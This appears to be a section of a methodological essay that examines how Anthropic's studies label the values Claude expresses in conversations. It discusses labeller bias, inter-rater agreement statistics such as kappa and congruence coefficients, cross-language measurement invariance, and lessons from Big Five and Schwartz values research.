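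Comparing models introduces a different kind of error, because the labeller may miss more expressions of a value in one model's replies than in another's. Two models might each challenge users' assumptions in 20 per cent of replies, one bluntly and the other gently. If the labeller detects 90 per cent of the blunt challenges and 60 per cent of the gentle ones, the measured rates will be 18 per cent for the first model and 12 per cent for the second.

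A sample can also be better suited to a demanding use than to a simple one. Because the 2026 sample has equal shares, it is better for comparing models than for describing normal traffic. The reverse is true of the 2025 sample.

To flag a change in a model, a developer has to know how much its scores vary when the model stays the same. Statistical significance is little help because the samples are so large. With 100,000 independent conversations, the standard error of a model's average score is about 0.003 standard deviations. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations between two such samples would be more than four times its standard error, but it might only reflect students using the model less over the summer. Comparing several pairs of weeks with no update between them would show how large a shift must be to be unusual.

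The developer also needs a fixed reference point. Because Anthropic's scores are relative to the sample's mean, adding a very cautious model would make the others look more deferential than before. Changing the labeller would cause a similar problem, unless the developer had the new one relabel some of the old conversations.

Korpman's results show why one setting isn't enough for this use either. In the two-copy test, Claude's spiritual language had almost disappeared by Opus 4.5. In monologues it didn't fall steeply until Opus 4.7, when it dropped to 12.5 per cent, and it fell again to 3.5 per cent with Opus 4.8. Someone using only the two-copy test would have credited the change to the wrong model.

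Logs alone don't provide enough evidence to forecast a model's behavior. A model that often recommends caution to people investing money may or may not be careful when it invests money itself. The labels could suggest what to test, but a forecast would still require running those tests.

### Where the studies ask for more

Both studies usually refer to values that Claude "expresses", and they hedge most of the sentences that go further. The uses they propose are more ambitious than this fairly cautious wording.

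In the conference version of their paper, for instance, Huang and colleagues say that learning which values Claude invokes in difficult or ambiguous tasks is "especially helpful for predicting model behavior". The associations behind this claim come from a single week of logs. They would support a forecast that Claude will keep mentioning healthy boundaries when people ask about relationships, as long as the model and its users stay roughly the same. That forecast is much narrower than a prediction of Claude's behaviour in general.

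The paper also suggests that the values Claude expresses in many contexts "may guide Claude's behavior", in a way "potentially analogous" to how psychologists think values work in people. The words "may" and "potentially" make this a hypothesis rather than a finding, but it is still about what causes Claude's behavior, and counting expressed values can't test that.

Huang and colleagues draw on revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, to justify counting values that Claude never states. The theory partly suits the modest reading, because Samuelson wanted to describe choices without making claims about the chooser's mind. But a shopper reveals a preference for apples over pears only if she takes apples when she could also have afforded pears, and a transcript doesn't include the other replies Claude could have given. Researchers could recover some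 of these by having the model answer the same message many times. If it leaves the decision to the user in 19 answers out of 20, that is stronger evidence of its priorities than one such answer.

The boldest language is in the post that announced the 2025 study, where Huang and colleagues write that when Claude strongly resists a user, it "might" be expressing its "deepest, most immovable values", much as hardship can reveal a person's core values. Strong resistance occurred in 3 per cent of the conversations, and Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted. A simpler explanation for this openness is that a model usually gives reasons when it refuses but doesn't have to when it complies. "Immovable" also implies that pressure won't change the model's answer. Yet the same post says that labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" most likely came from jailbreaks, which suggests that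 some users did get Claude to change its answers.

Anthropic's two studies differ on evaluation before release. The 2025 post says the method "can't be used pre-deployment" because it needs a large amount of real conversation. The 2026 post proposes to profile models both before and after release, but doesn't specify which conversations the earlier profile would use. A developer could replay old ones, but after the first reply, the user's messages respond to what the old model wrote, so the new model would be continuing the old model's conversation. The developer could also have another model play the user. With either method, a conclusion about conversations with real users after release would be a forecast, and would need evidence that such forecasts are accurate.

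Anthropic's proposal would produce some of that evidence, since anyone with both profiles could check how well the first predicted the second. For future work, the 2026 post also suggests looking for correlations between value profiles and problematic behaviour, such as departures from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character it wants Claude to have. A second planned experiment would alter Claude's character training or its instructions to see whether the profile shifts as expected. That would show that training changes the scores, but not what else had changed, because a model trained to be more cautious might give more warnings and take just as many risks.

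## Do readers agree on which values a text expresses?

The cautious position assumes that different readers would find roughly the same values in a set of replies. If they wouldn't, a finding such as "Claude expressed humility in 5 per cent of replies" partly reflects who labelled them.

### Approving a label and choosing one

Huang and colleagues had six people check the labeller's output for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The annotators thought of the values they would have named, then judged whether the labeller had covered these and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation. They accepted the output in 98.8 per cent of cases, presumably 79 of the 80. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test how well the annotators agreed with one another.

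A reviewer can approve a list of labels they would never have written. Suppose a reply supports ten labels equally well, and two labellers each pick four of them at random. They will share only 1.6 labels on average, but a reviewer who accepts any reasonable list will approve both. Seeing a label also makes it easier to accept, because someone who would never have thought of "prudence" may agree that it fits once they read it. Having their own list in mind only partly protects against this, since reviewers can easily decide that "clarity" covers what they meant by "directness".

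The annotators accepted a somewhat smaller share of the labeller's answers when it had to choose one from a fixed set. They accepted 90 per cent of its answers about how Claude responded to the user's values, for which it had seven options such as "mild support" and "reframing". A stricter check would have people label the conversations without seeing anyone else's labels, then compare the results.

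### Agreement by chance

Even blind agreement can mislead when a label is rare. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 replies and each marks 20 as expressing humility, but only 5 of those replies are the same. They still agree on 97% of the replies, mostly because there are 965 that neither of them marked.

| | Second reader marks it | Second reader doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader marks it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
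| First reader doesn't | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two readers agreed on whether humility was present for 970 of the 1,000 replies, or 97 per cent. But of the 35 replies in which at least one reader found humility, both found it in only 5. If each had marked 20 replies at random, they would have agreed on about 96 per cent of the replies, because .02 × .02 + .98 × .98 = .9608.

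A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (.97 − .9608) / (1 − .9608) = .0092 / .0392 ≈ .23

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so .23 is weak. Percentage agreement can also be high despite a low kappa with Anthropic's list of 339 values, since a single reply will express only a few of them. Two labellers who each marked seven values and had none in common would still agree that the other 325 were absent, which is 96 per cent agreement.

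*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, had two experts label 100 replies blind and independently. They agreed 77.5 per cent of the time, with a kappa of .58. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had explicitly apologised (.91), but much less on what it had done with the disputed claim (.54). On that second question, the labelling model agreed with a human expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so the distinction seems hard to draw. Most value labels are probably more like the second question, because identifying a value such as humility takes more interpretation than spotting an apology.

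### What a thousand readers saw

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, tested how far ordinary readers agree on which values a post expresses. They asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from the social network X for 19 values in Schwartz's theory, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 posts, which produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. Everyone first had to complete a short training exercise and pass a test.

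The readers still disagreed a great deal. In one post, an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One reader thought the post expressed the values of caring and dependability, because people should thank those who inspire them. Another thought the post was about the player's success and expressed the value of achievement.

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which compares the order in which two sets of ratings place the 19 values.

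| A person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's ratings | .20 |
| GPT-4o's ratings | .17 |
| The average of everyone else's ratings | .26 |
| GPT-4o after training on posts that people agreed about | .29 |
| A model fitted to that person | .33 |

For the last model, each person answered 25 extra questions, chosen because earlier readers had disagreed about them. A statistical model used the answers to adjust the trained GPT-4o's ratings towards that person's way of reading.

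Epstein and colleagues point out that the correlations probably understate agreement. Most values score 0 on most posts, so two people who find one value each, but different ones, get a correlation slightly below zero. Two people who find no values agree perfectly, but the analysis must leave them out because their correlation is undefined. The comparison between rows is more informative than the size of any one figure.

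Agreement about particular values is also hard to interpret. People's ratings differed most for humility, caring and dependability, and least for personal security, dominance and resources. But the last three also had some of the lowest average ratings, so people likely agreed on them partly because nearly everyone answered 0, which is the rare-label problem again.

Epstein and colleagues interpret the results through perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators can be meaningful and not simply errors. On this view, the values a post expresses depend partly on who reads it. Their best evidence is that for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. People who care about achievement, for example, may notice it more readily.

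The results support a moderate version of this view. About three-quarters of the personalised model's improvement over the ordinary GPT-4o came from training on posts that people agreed about, so readers evidently have a good deal in common that GPT-4o had missed. The remaining quarter came with the personal adjustment, and some of that may be due to the personalised model's extra training data.

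Some disagreement is also error. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) looked at cases where the majority of human annotators disagreed with the majority of three language models about harmful requests. The annotators had often put a conversation in one category, such as financial harm, and overlooked that it also belonged in another, such as non-violent crime. Three models from different companies, using the same detailed definitions, were unanimous more often than three people. Better definitions would presumably help with values too, although people may disagree about what humility is as well as where it appears.

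Posts on X are short and often lack context, so readers might agree more about an AI system's replies, which tend to include explicit reasons. But they might agree less when using Anthropic's list of 339 values, because Epstein and colleagues' readers were trained and had only 19 values to consider.

If the values a text expresses depend partly on the reader, a taxonomy based on a single labeller doesn't show how many other readers would agree with it. One post in the study pointed out that not every disability is visible. Readers all agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they were divided about humility. A labeller that marks values as present or absent might mark concern and humility as present, as if they were equally clear. Researchers could instead report what share of a varied panel found each value in a reply.

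The axes might also depend on the reader. If readers differ only in how readily they mark a value, the same values should still tend to occur together. But if one group reads a reply as expressing caring and another reads it as expressing achievement, their labels could produce different axes. Researchers could check this by computing the axes separately for each group.

### Whose value is it?

Readers can agree that a text expresses a value but disagree about whose value it is. Another post in Epstein and colleagues' study warned of a solar storm. One reader saw care for others in the decision to share the news, while another saw humility and a love of nature in the storm the post described.

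The same distinction applies to the prayer that Claude writes on request. Huang and colleagues note that devotion guides the wording, so it counts as an AI value under their definition even if Claude is only going along with the request. They found it easier to tell compliance from endorsement in fiction than in real-world content such as advertising. When a user asked for a persuasive social media post, their labeller often recorded "strong support" for the user's values, even though the task was to express those values forcefully.

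The labelling instructions could also lead the labeller to attribute a value to Claude by default. If a user pasted in someone else's speech about thrift and asked Claude to polish it, the labeller was told not to count thrift as the user's value. The main instructions for labelling Claude's values had no such exception, so the labeller could record thrift as Claude's value.

One way to tell whether a value in a text is Claude's own or comes from the request is to vary the request. Suppose Claude writes equally devout prayers for a Catholic and a Hindu, and an equally heartfelt secular eulogy for an atheist. The devotion depends on who is asking, so it is little evidence of Claude's own values. If all three texts are tactful towards the mourners even though nobody asked for tact, then tact is a better candidate.

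Anthropic's 2026 study does something similar statistically by controlling for task, but the 2025 percentages are not corrected this way. A simple improvement would be for the labeller to record whether each value appears in Claude's own voice or in text Claude wrote for someone else to use.

### Claude as a reader of Claude

In both Anthropic studies, the labeller was itself a Claude model. Huang and colleagues see a risk that Claude's training, which emphasises helpfulness, may predispose it to find helpfulness in what it reads. But they think Claude may also understand the principles behind a reply better than another model would. Their instructions for finding values did not identify the assistant as Claude, though the researchers note that it is often recognisable.

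That advantage would help someone who wanted to know what Anthropic's training was meant to achieve, but it is less useful for finding out what a reader would see. If Claude answers a medical question with several qualifications, a labeller with similar training may recognise intellectual humility where a worried patient sees evasion. The patient's reading matters more if the taxonomy is supposed to describe what users encounter.

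A constant bias does little harm when the aim is to compare models. If the labeller finds too much helpfulness in every model's replies by the same amount, the differences between models stay the same. It's more serious if the labeller favours replies that resemble its own, and in 2026 Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own replies alongside those of two Opus models. Researchers can test for such favouritism by having models from two companies label both companies' replies. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

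| Share of replies labelled "helpfulness" | Claude's replies | Gemini's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude as labeller | 60% | 50% |
| Gemini as labeller | 50% | 60% |

Averaged over the two labellers, the models are equally helpful, at 55 per cent. From Claude's labels alone, a reader would have concluded that Claude was more helpful. Anthropic could hardly send its users' conversations to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own computers as a second labeller. Its check on translated conversations tested for bias between languages, which is a different problem from bias between labellers.

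How much the choice of labeller matters seems to depend on the question. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a study of persuasion, GLM-5.2 relabelled a whole collection of texts that GPT-5.1 had labelled. The two models agreed with kappas of .75 on types of statement and .82 on persuasion strategies. Agreement was much lower when eight models judged whether an argument would change a belief, with kappas from .19 to .55 between pairs.

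On the two labelling tasks, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Two people who labelled samples of 100 items had agreement scores of .45 for types of statement and .66 for strategies. The models may have applied the definitions more consistently. They may also have learned the same associations between words from similar training text, in which case a second model would repeat the first one's mistakes.

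### Agreeing for the wrong reason

Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that a labeller's agreement with careful human readers would show reliability rather than validity, because the same cue can mislead both people and models. In one of Pita's examples, a study by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their scores correlated with one another at between .21 and .35, but at only about .12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the human raters took negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

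Value labels could go wrong in the same way. If human and model raters both count "I could be wrong" as a sign of humility, they will agree that a reply containing it is humble, even if the model that wrote the reply never changes its answers when corrected.

Pita also describes how the wording of the instructions can reverse a result. On one set of texts, a model found appeals to authority 96 per cent more often than human coders did. When researchers added worked examples to its instructions, it found them 38 per cent less often than the coders on the same texts. Labels for care were much more stable. A taxonomy could therefore contain both trustworthy and very poor categories, and an average agreement score wouldn't show which were which.

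Agreement on moral verdicts is particularly weak evidence of agreement on values. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with the majority of human annotators on moral verdicts, with a kappa of about .85, but people and models differed in the grounds they chose for them. A value label is more like a ground than a verdict because it names a consideration behind the reply.

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compares a language model's scores for texts with the writers' own survey answers. It uses 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation. Each respondent had written a free text and answered survey questions about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can find out how an AI system reached a decision). The model scored the texts for the same three concerns five times, and the five sets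 of scores correlated with one another at above .99. But the scores correlated with the survey answers at only .03 for safety, .18 for rights and .10 for explainability.

These near-identical scores show only that the model was consistent, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people. The model was also instructed to judge whether a text talked about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't assume that the survey answers are the truth. They found that the gap depended on who was writing. Relative to other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in their public texts than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less. The model may have recorded public statements quite well, but anyone who used its scores to infer respondents' survey answers would have been badly misled.

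Pita's remedy is to break a construct into the parts that are essential according to its theory. The model answers a question about each part and quotes the words that justify its answer, and a stated rule then combines the answers into a label. For respect for autonomy, the questions might include whether the decision was the user's to make and whether the reply left that decision open. A critic could then see which answer was wrong.

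Pita restricts this method to constructs that have a theory before labelling begins, so values mined from conversations do not currently qualify. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the label "transparency" while reading replies, and nobody had first specified what a transparent reply must contain. Researchers could now write that definition and test it on conversations that were not used to produce the label.

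## Does the structure repeat across languages and models?

If "warm" and "encouraging" go together partly because English speakers use the words in similar ways, speakers of another language might group the same replies differently. Psychologists had the same worry about the Big Five model of personality and spent decades testing whether its five factors appear in other languages, with mixed results.

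### Importing a questionnaire

The easiest way to look for the five factors in another country is to translate a questionnaire that already measures them, as Robert McCrae and Paul Costa did with their Revised NEO Personality Inventory. According to *Personalizing Mobile Apps for Health Behavioral Change According to Personality*, the five factors appeared consistently in the German, Portuguese, Hebrew, Chinese, Korean and Japanese versions. A later study found the American structure across 50 cultures on several continents, though most of the participants were students. In *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023) treat the structure as a near universal, meaning that it holds in most societies but not necessarily in all.

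This is real evidence, because the translated items could have failed to form the same groups. But it is weaker than it looks, because a translated questionnaire contains only items written to measure five factors. Suppose the speakers of some language care a great deal about whether a person honours obligations to relatives. If the questionnaire has no items about this, no factor for it can appear. The analysis may then correctly find five factors in the items, even though describing the speakers might take a different number.

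### Starting again from local words

A lexical study avoids the problem by taking its terms from a dictionary of the local language and looking for factors in local people's ratings. Saucier and Goldberg sharply distinguish such indigenous studies from those that import a framework and check how well it fits.

Early lexical studies in Dutch, German and English found versions of the Big Five. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (Saucier, 2009) reports that a later Hungarian study did not find the Big Five among its first five factors and supported six factors instead, and that Italian and French studies gave similar results. In 2004 Ashton and colleagues showed that much the same six factors appear in seven languages, including Korean and Polish. The additional factor runs from honest and sincere to greedy and conceited. Honesty formed a separate factor in these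 studies when people were being described, whereas in Peabody and Goldberg's English data it did so only in judgements of meaning.

The choice of words to study matters as much as the language. Most lexical studies follow Allport and Odbert in leaving out evaluative words, passing states, and words for someone's effect on others, such as "charming". Eight studies kept many of these words, two in English and the others in Chinese, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish. Each had between 565 and 1,531 participants. None reproduced the Big Five, not even the two in English, although Saucier found six themes that recurred across most of the eight.

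Coarser structures recur more reliably. In 2010 Boele De Raad and colleagues compared 14 sets of trait words from 12 languages and concluded that only three factors were fully replicable. *Personality traits across countries* calls the three factors found in such research affiliation, order and dynamism, which resemble agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Saucier and Goldberg had already proposed rules for what an analyst will find at each level of detail.

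| Factors kept | What usually appears |
|---|---|
| One | Desirable against undesirable qualities |
| Two | Dynamism (being active and forceful) and social propriety |
| Three | Broad versions of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness |
| Four to eight | Sociability, warmth, orderliness and anxiety on separate factors, with other traits attached to them in ways that vary by language |

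Saucier and colleagues later used evidence from nine languages to argue for a two-factor structure much like the one in the second row. If value labels behave like trait words, Anthropic's first one or two axes should recur in more languages than the full set of four. But a factor that only separates good qualities from bad ones may appear in every language and still provide little information about any individual.

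### How alike must two factors be?

Two researchers can both call a factor "warmth" and mean different things by it. To compare factors without relying on their names, psychologists compare loadings, the numbers that show how strongly each item is tied to a factor. Suppose an analysis of Claude's replies produced a warmth factor in each of two languages, with these invented loadings:

| Label | First language | Second language |
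|---|---|---|
| warmth | .7 | .6 |
| encouragement | .6 | .2 |
| playfulness | .5 | .1 |
| courtesy | .1 | .7 |

The congruence coefficient multiplies the two loadings for each label, adds up the products and divides by a term that corrects for the size of the loadings:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

The numerator is .42 + .12 + .05 + .07 = .66. The squared loadings add up to 1.11 in the first language and .90 in the second, so the denominator, the square root of their product, is almost exactly 1. The coefficient is therefore about .66, well below the .85 that researchers usually require to call two factors fairly similar. The factor is mostly about cheerful support in the first language and good manners in the second.

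A high coefficient can also be misleading. If the loadings were .6, .5, .5 and .4 in one language and .4, .5, .5 and .6 in the other, the coefficient would be .96, even though the label with the highest loading in one language has the lowest in the other. The coefficient is high because all the loadings are positive and moderate in size, so it's best to look at the loadings as well.

In practice, congruence coefficients between languages are often modest. Saucier reports that De Raad and colleagues compared the six-factor structures from 13 lexical studies, two at a time, and found an average congruence of .75. Five-factor structures gave about the same figure. The researchers had first rotated one structure to match the other as closely as possible, which tends to raise the coefficient. Imperfect translations would lower it, and only about 30 per cent of the words in one study typically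 had a counterpart in another. The factors therefore show some resemblance, but an average of .75 is too low to show that they are the same.

### The Tsimane and the defenders

Michael Gurven and colleagues reported the best-known failure in 2013. They gave a translated Big Five questionnaire to 632 Tsimane adults in the Bolivian Amazon, who live by farming and foraging and mostly cannot read. The five factors did not appear in their answers, or in 430 adults' descriptions of their spouses. *Personality traits across countries* identifies the two factors that did appear as prosociality, which resembles agreeableness, and industriousness, which resembles conscientiousness.

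The Tsimane may differ from one another in fewer independent ways. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* raises the possibility that all five factors emerge only in sufficiently complex societies. It also notes that people may use only two or three factors to describe a politician they know mainly through the media. The number of factors may depend partly on how well the raters know their subject.

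Defenders of the Big Five reply that the fault lies with the questionnaire rather than the theory. People with little schooling may find abstract statements about themselves confusing, some respondents agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and translated items may not mean what the originals did. A large 2019 study by Laajaj and colleagues gives this reply some support. They analysed face-to-face surveys from 23 low- and middle-income countries and found that the questions generally failed to measure the intended traits, but they got much better results from people in the same countries who answered online. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* suggests that the online respondents may be better able to give coherent answers. It also cites a 19-country study in which the reliability of a short Big Five questionnaire was closely related to national educational achievement.

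The reply works less well for the Tsimane. Gurven and colleagues found no better fit among those who had been to school or spoke Spanish. Removing the reverse-worded items, which distort results when people agree with everything, produced roughly three of the five factors, but the overall fit remained poor. Even the online results are ambiguous, because people who choose to take a personality test online may differ from others in personality as well as reading ability.

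*Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology* suggests collecting ratings of acquaintances in traditional settings where people find it awkward to rate themselves but readily describe others. The five factors became the standard for comparison partly because of where psychologists first looked, and the paper argues that the field would almost certainly have had a different starting point if the research had begun with several languages of Asia or Africa.

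### A circle that could be wrong

Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values makes a riskier prediction. It places ten values around a circle, roughly in the order self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Neighbouring values serve compatible goals, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so someone who prizes novelty should care relatively little about conformity.

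Ten items can be arranged in a circle in 181,440 different orders, counting mirror images as the same. Real tests allow small departures from the predicted order, but even a rough match would be unlikely by chance. By contrast, factor analysis will return some factors from almost any data, and Anthropic's method involved no prediction about which values should group together.

Scharfbillig, Reitis‑Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, cite support for Schwartz's theory from hundreds of samples in more than 80 countries. But *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a finding that Schwartz's model replicates less well in societies with low socioeconomic development, much as Big Five questionnaires do.

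Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, but Scharfbillig and colleagues studied text, which is closer to what Anthropic did. They recruited 66 annotators with experience researching values to label the values in news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, including Bulgarian, Hebrew and Turkish. The dataset has 74,231 sentences. As a first check, they looked at which values occurred in the same sentence more often than their overall frequencies would predict.

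Several pairs of values fit the theory. Hedonism occurred with its neighbour stimulation, and tradition with benevolence, while universalism and achievement tended not to occur together. But hedonism and tradition, which are far apart on the circle, occurred together 2.41 times as often as expected. The researchers attribute this to passages about traditional festivities and national celebrations. Power and hedonism, which have only achievement between them, occurred together only 0.21 times as often as expected.

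These ratios cover the whole dataset, so they don't show whether each language follows the circle. They also rest on few cases, because the annotators had instructions to prefer a single dominant value for each sentence. Still, the festivals are a warning that a conversation's topic can make values occur together. If Claude helps many people plan Diwali dinners, "tradition" and "enjoyment" will appear together in its replies because festivals involve both, not because of how Claude ranks its values.

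Researchers could test the same theory on Claude's conversations by taking the labels that Huang and colleagues matched to Schwartz's values, writing down the predicted order, and checking it separately in each language. A good match would be more convincing than finding another set of axes, because the order was predicted in advance. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because a theory about what people want for themselves may not apply to a system that mostly helps other people with their aims.

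### Same structure, different zero

Comparing averages across languages requires measurement invariance, the condition that a measure relates to its construct in the same way in every group compared. Two languages can have the same factors without meeting this condition. Psychologists usually test for invariance in stages.

| Level | What has to match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
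|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The broad structure |
| Metric | How strongly each item responds to the factor | Differences within each group |
| Scalar | The typical answers of people at the same level of the trait | The groups' averages |

Celsius and Kelvin thermometers have metric invariance without scalar invariance. They show the same difference between yesterday's temperature and today's, but a room that reads 20 on the Celsius thermometer reads about 293 on the Kelvin one.

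With values, the lower rows of the table can fail in many ways. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research in which people in Brazil associated protecting the environment with saving water, while people in the United Kingdom associated it with recycling. A survey that asked only about recycling would make Brazilians look less concerned about nature than they are.

In the 19-country study cited in the Mongolia paper, the short Big Five questionnaire had good configural invariance and acceptable metric invariance, but not full scalar invariance. *Similar Personality Patterns Are Associated with Empathy in Four Different Countries* cites a result in which only configural invariance held. Without full scalar invariance, rankings of countries by average extraversion are doubtful even where the five factors appear.

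### One set of axes for twenty languages

Anthropic compared languages by the average position of their conversations on four axes. It computed the axes from the pooled sample and used the same ones for every language. The languages it names at the ends of the axes are listed below.

| Axis | Towards the first end | Towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Arabic | English |
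| Warmth vs. Rigor | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

The languages differed most on Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, playfulness and praise for the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it showed rigor by challenging assumptions, making corrections and asking for evidence. In Dutch, Claude was more likely to admit its mistakes.

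The table lists Arabic at the Deference and Brevity ends of the two axes, and English at the Caution and Depth ends. The same ends were paired in the comparison of models. A few extreme cases aren't conclusive, but they add to the suspicion that the two axes mostly capture one difference when researchers use them to compare groups.

Anthropic suggests two possible explanations. Claude's training data contains far more text in some languages than in others, and the mix of text varies, so training may have instilled the intended character less consistently in some languages. Claude may also be following different conversational norms, and some of that variation could be desirable. Both explanations assume that the measured differences are differences in Claude.

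Languages can be compared on shared axes only if the axes mean the same thing in each language, and pooling can hide cases where they don't. Suppose "warmth" and "rigor" correlate at −.3 in 15 languages and +.3 in the other 5. With equal samples, and labels equally common everywhere, the pooled correlation is −.15, so the analysis may still produce an axis with warmth at one end and rigor at the other. In the other five languages, where the two tend to occur together, replies that are both warm and rigorous would land in the middle of the axis, next to replies that are neither, so the average for such a language would have no clear meaning.

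Another concern about pooling, that differences between languages could in principle create an axis by themselves, is minor. Suppose "warmth" and "humour" are unrelated within every language, but both appear in 40 per cent of replies in half of the languages and in 20 per cent in the other half. The pooled correlation would be only about .05, far too weak to account for an axis.

Anthropic's sample is large enough to test the more serious possibility. It has about 15,000 conversations in each language, so researchers could compute the axes separately for each of the 20 languages and calculate each set's congruence with the pooled axes. They would have to allow for rotation because, as Saucier and Goldberg point out, a structure can recur in a strict sense, with the same axes, or in a looser one, with the same overall space but axes that point in different directions. If Hindi and English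 agreed only in the looser sense, the labels would still have a shared structure, but "Hindi is warmer" would need a new definition of warmth that suited both languages.

Separate axes would not remove the influence of the word list. The list consists of English labels that Huang and colleagues drew from conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models, so the 2026 study is more like a translated questionnaire than a lexical study. With a fixed list, researchers can find that Korean replies contain more or less of an English category, but not that Korean speakers would have divided the replies differently. The list does include some ideas from other cultures, such as "filial piety". In the equivalent of a lexical study, the labeller would read Korean conversations, name the values in Korean and group them before anyone translated them. Saucier and Goldberg suspect that the theme of a cluster of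 words carries over between languages better than a single word does, so it would be better to compare clusters.

### What translated conversations can show

The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages. This is a sound test because a conversation that means the same thing in Turkish as in English should get the same labels, so any consistent difference must come from the labeller or the translation.

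Such a check can detect smaller biases if it includes more conversations in each language. Suppose conversations' positions on an axis correlate at .8 between the original and translated versions. With 800 conversations per language, the standard error of the average shift is about .02 standard deviations. With 100 per language, it is about .06, and the check could easily miss a bias of .10, which is as large as Opus 4.6's lean towards Rigor. A check that covers eight languages also leaves out at least 12 of the 20.

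Politeness is a deeper problem because Hindi has several words for "you", and a translator has to choose one even if the English original was neutral. If the labeller then finds more warmth in the Hindi version, the label may be wrong, or it may reflect respect that the Hindi really does express. Hindi speakers would have to judge whether the polite form sounds warm or is just what they would expect from an assistant. If it is just expected, it raises the warmth score of nearly every Hindi reply by about the same amount.

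Conversely, a labeller could pass the translation test and still misread ordinary Hindi conversations. A translation of Claude's English reply keeps that reply's content, including its jokes and its way of giving bad news. It can't show how the labeller treats the phrases Claude tends to use when it writes in Hindi from the start.

Agreement between annotators also varies by language. Scharfbillig and colleagues measured agreement on the ten basic values in the political texts with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Alpha was .70 for the Greek group and only .37 for the German group. Both groups had followed the same training and protocol, so good agreement in one language is weak evidence of good agreement in another.

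Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Researchers could test this by planting five faults in a plan, requesting feedback on it many times in each language, and recording how many faults each reply mentions and whether it advises going ahead. If the Hindi replies mention the same faults in kinder words, the difference is in tone. If they omit faults that the Russian replies mention, Hindi speakers are getting worse advice, regardless of which values the replies are labeled with.

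### Do language models have a common structure?

Researchers have also given language models questionnaires written for people. Tom Sühr and colleagues prompted models to adopt different personalities and found that the models' answers did not separate into the five factors found in people's answers. Sanne Peereboom and colleagues compared the structure of people's and models' answers to two personality questionnaires and concluded in 2025 that the questionnaires did not measure the same constructs in both.

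These results count against giving models a questionnaire written for people and interpreting the scores as we would a person's. Because the measure is imported, the results don't show that models have no structure of their own, just as the Tsimane results don't show that Tsimane people have no personalities.

The structures that researchers have built from models' own words don't yet agree either. Ye and colleagues found five factors, Biedma and colleagues three, and Anthropic four axes. Some names are similar, such as Biedma and colleagues' "competence" and Ye and colleagues' "self-competence", but similar names are poor evidence that the factors match. As Saucier explains, the standard measures of similarity between factors need either the same subjects or the same variables. These projects share neither. They used different word lists, and two of them compared prompted models while Anthropic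 compared conversations. Researchers could fix this by scoring one large set of replies with all three systems and checking which scores correlate.

There is better evidence that models keep their rank order when the language changes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices and recorded how often each model chose the option at one end of a value dimension. Its two dimensions come from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists use to compare national cultures. Eleven of the models also received the scenarios in Russian. The study also varied the topic, the model's assigned role and the randomness of its answers. It found that the models stayed in much the same order throughout, even where absolute scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale.

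This fits the thermometer comparison rather well. Comparing a model's scores across languages may mean little, while the ranking of models within each language holds up. But Didenko and colleagues started with two dimensions from an existing theory, so their results show that the scores are stable, but not that models naturally differ along those dimensions.

Anthropic's data would allow a similar test. With about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language, the standard error of a difference between two models is about .02 standard deviations. In the pooled data, Sonnet 4.6 was warmer than either Opus model by more than ten times that amount, so researchers could check whether it is the warmest of the three in every language. If the order were random, it would come first in about 7 of the 20 languages. If it came first in all 20, a verbal habit specific to one language, such as English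 or Hindi, could not explain the result, but a labelling habit that is present in every language still could.

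## Do models keep the same profile across situations?

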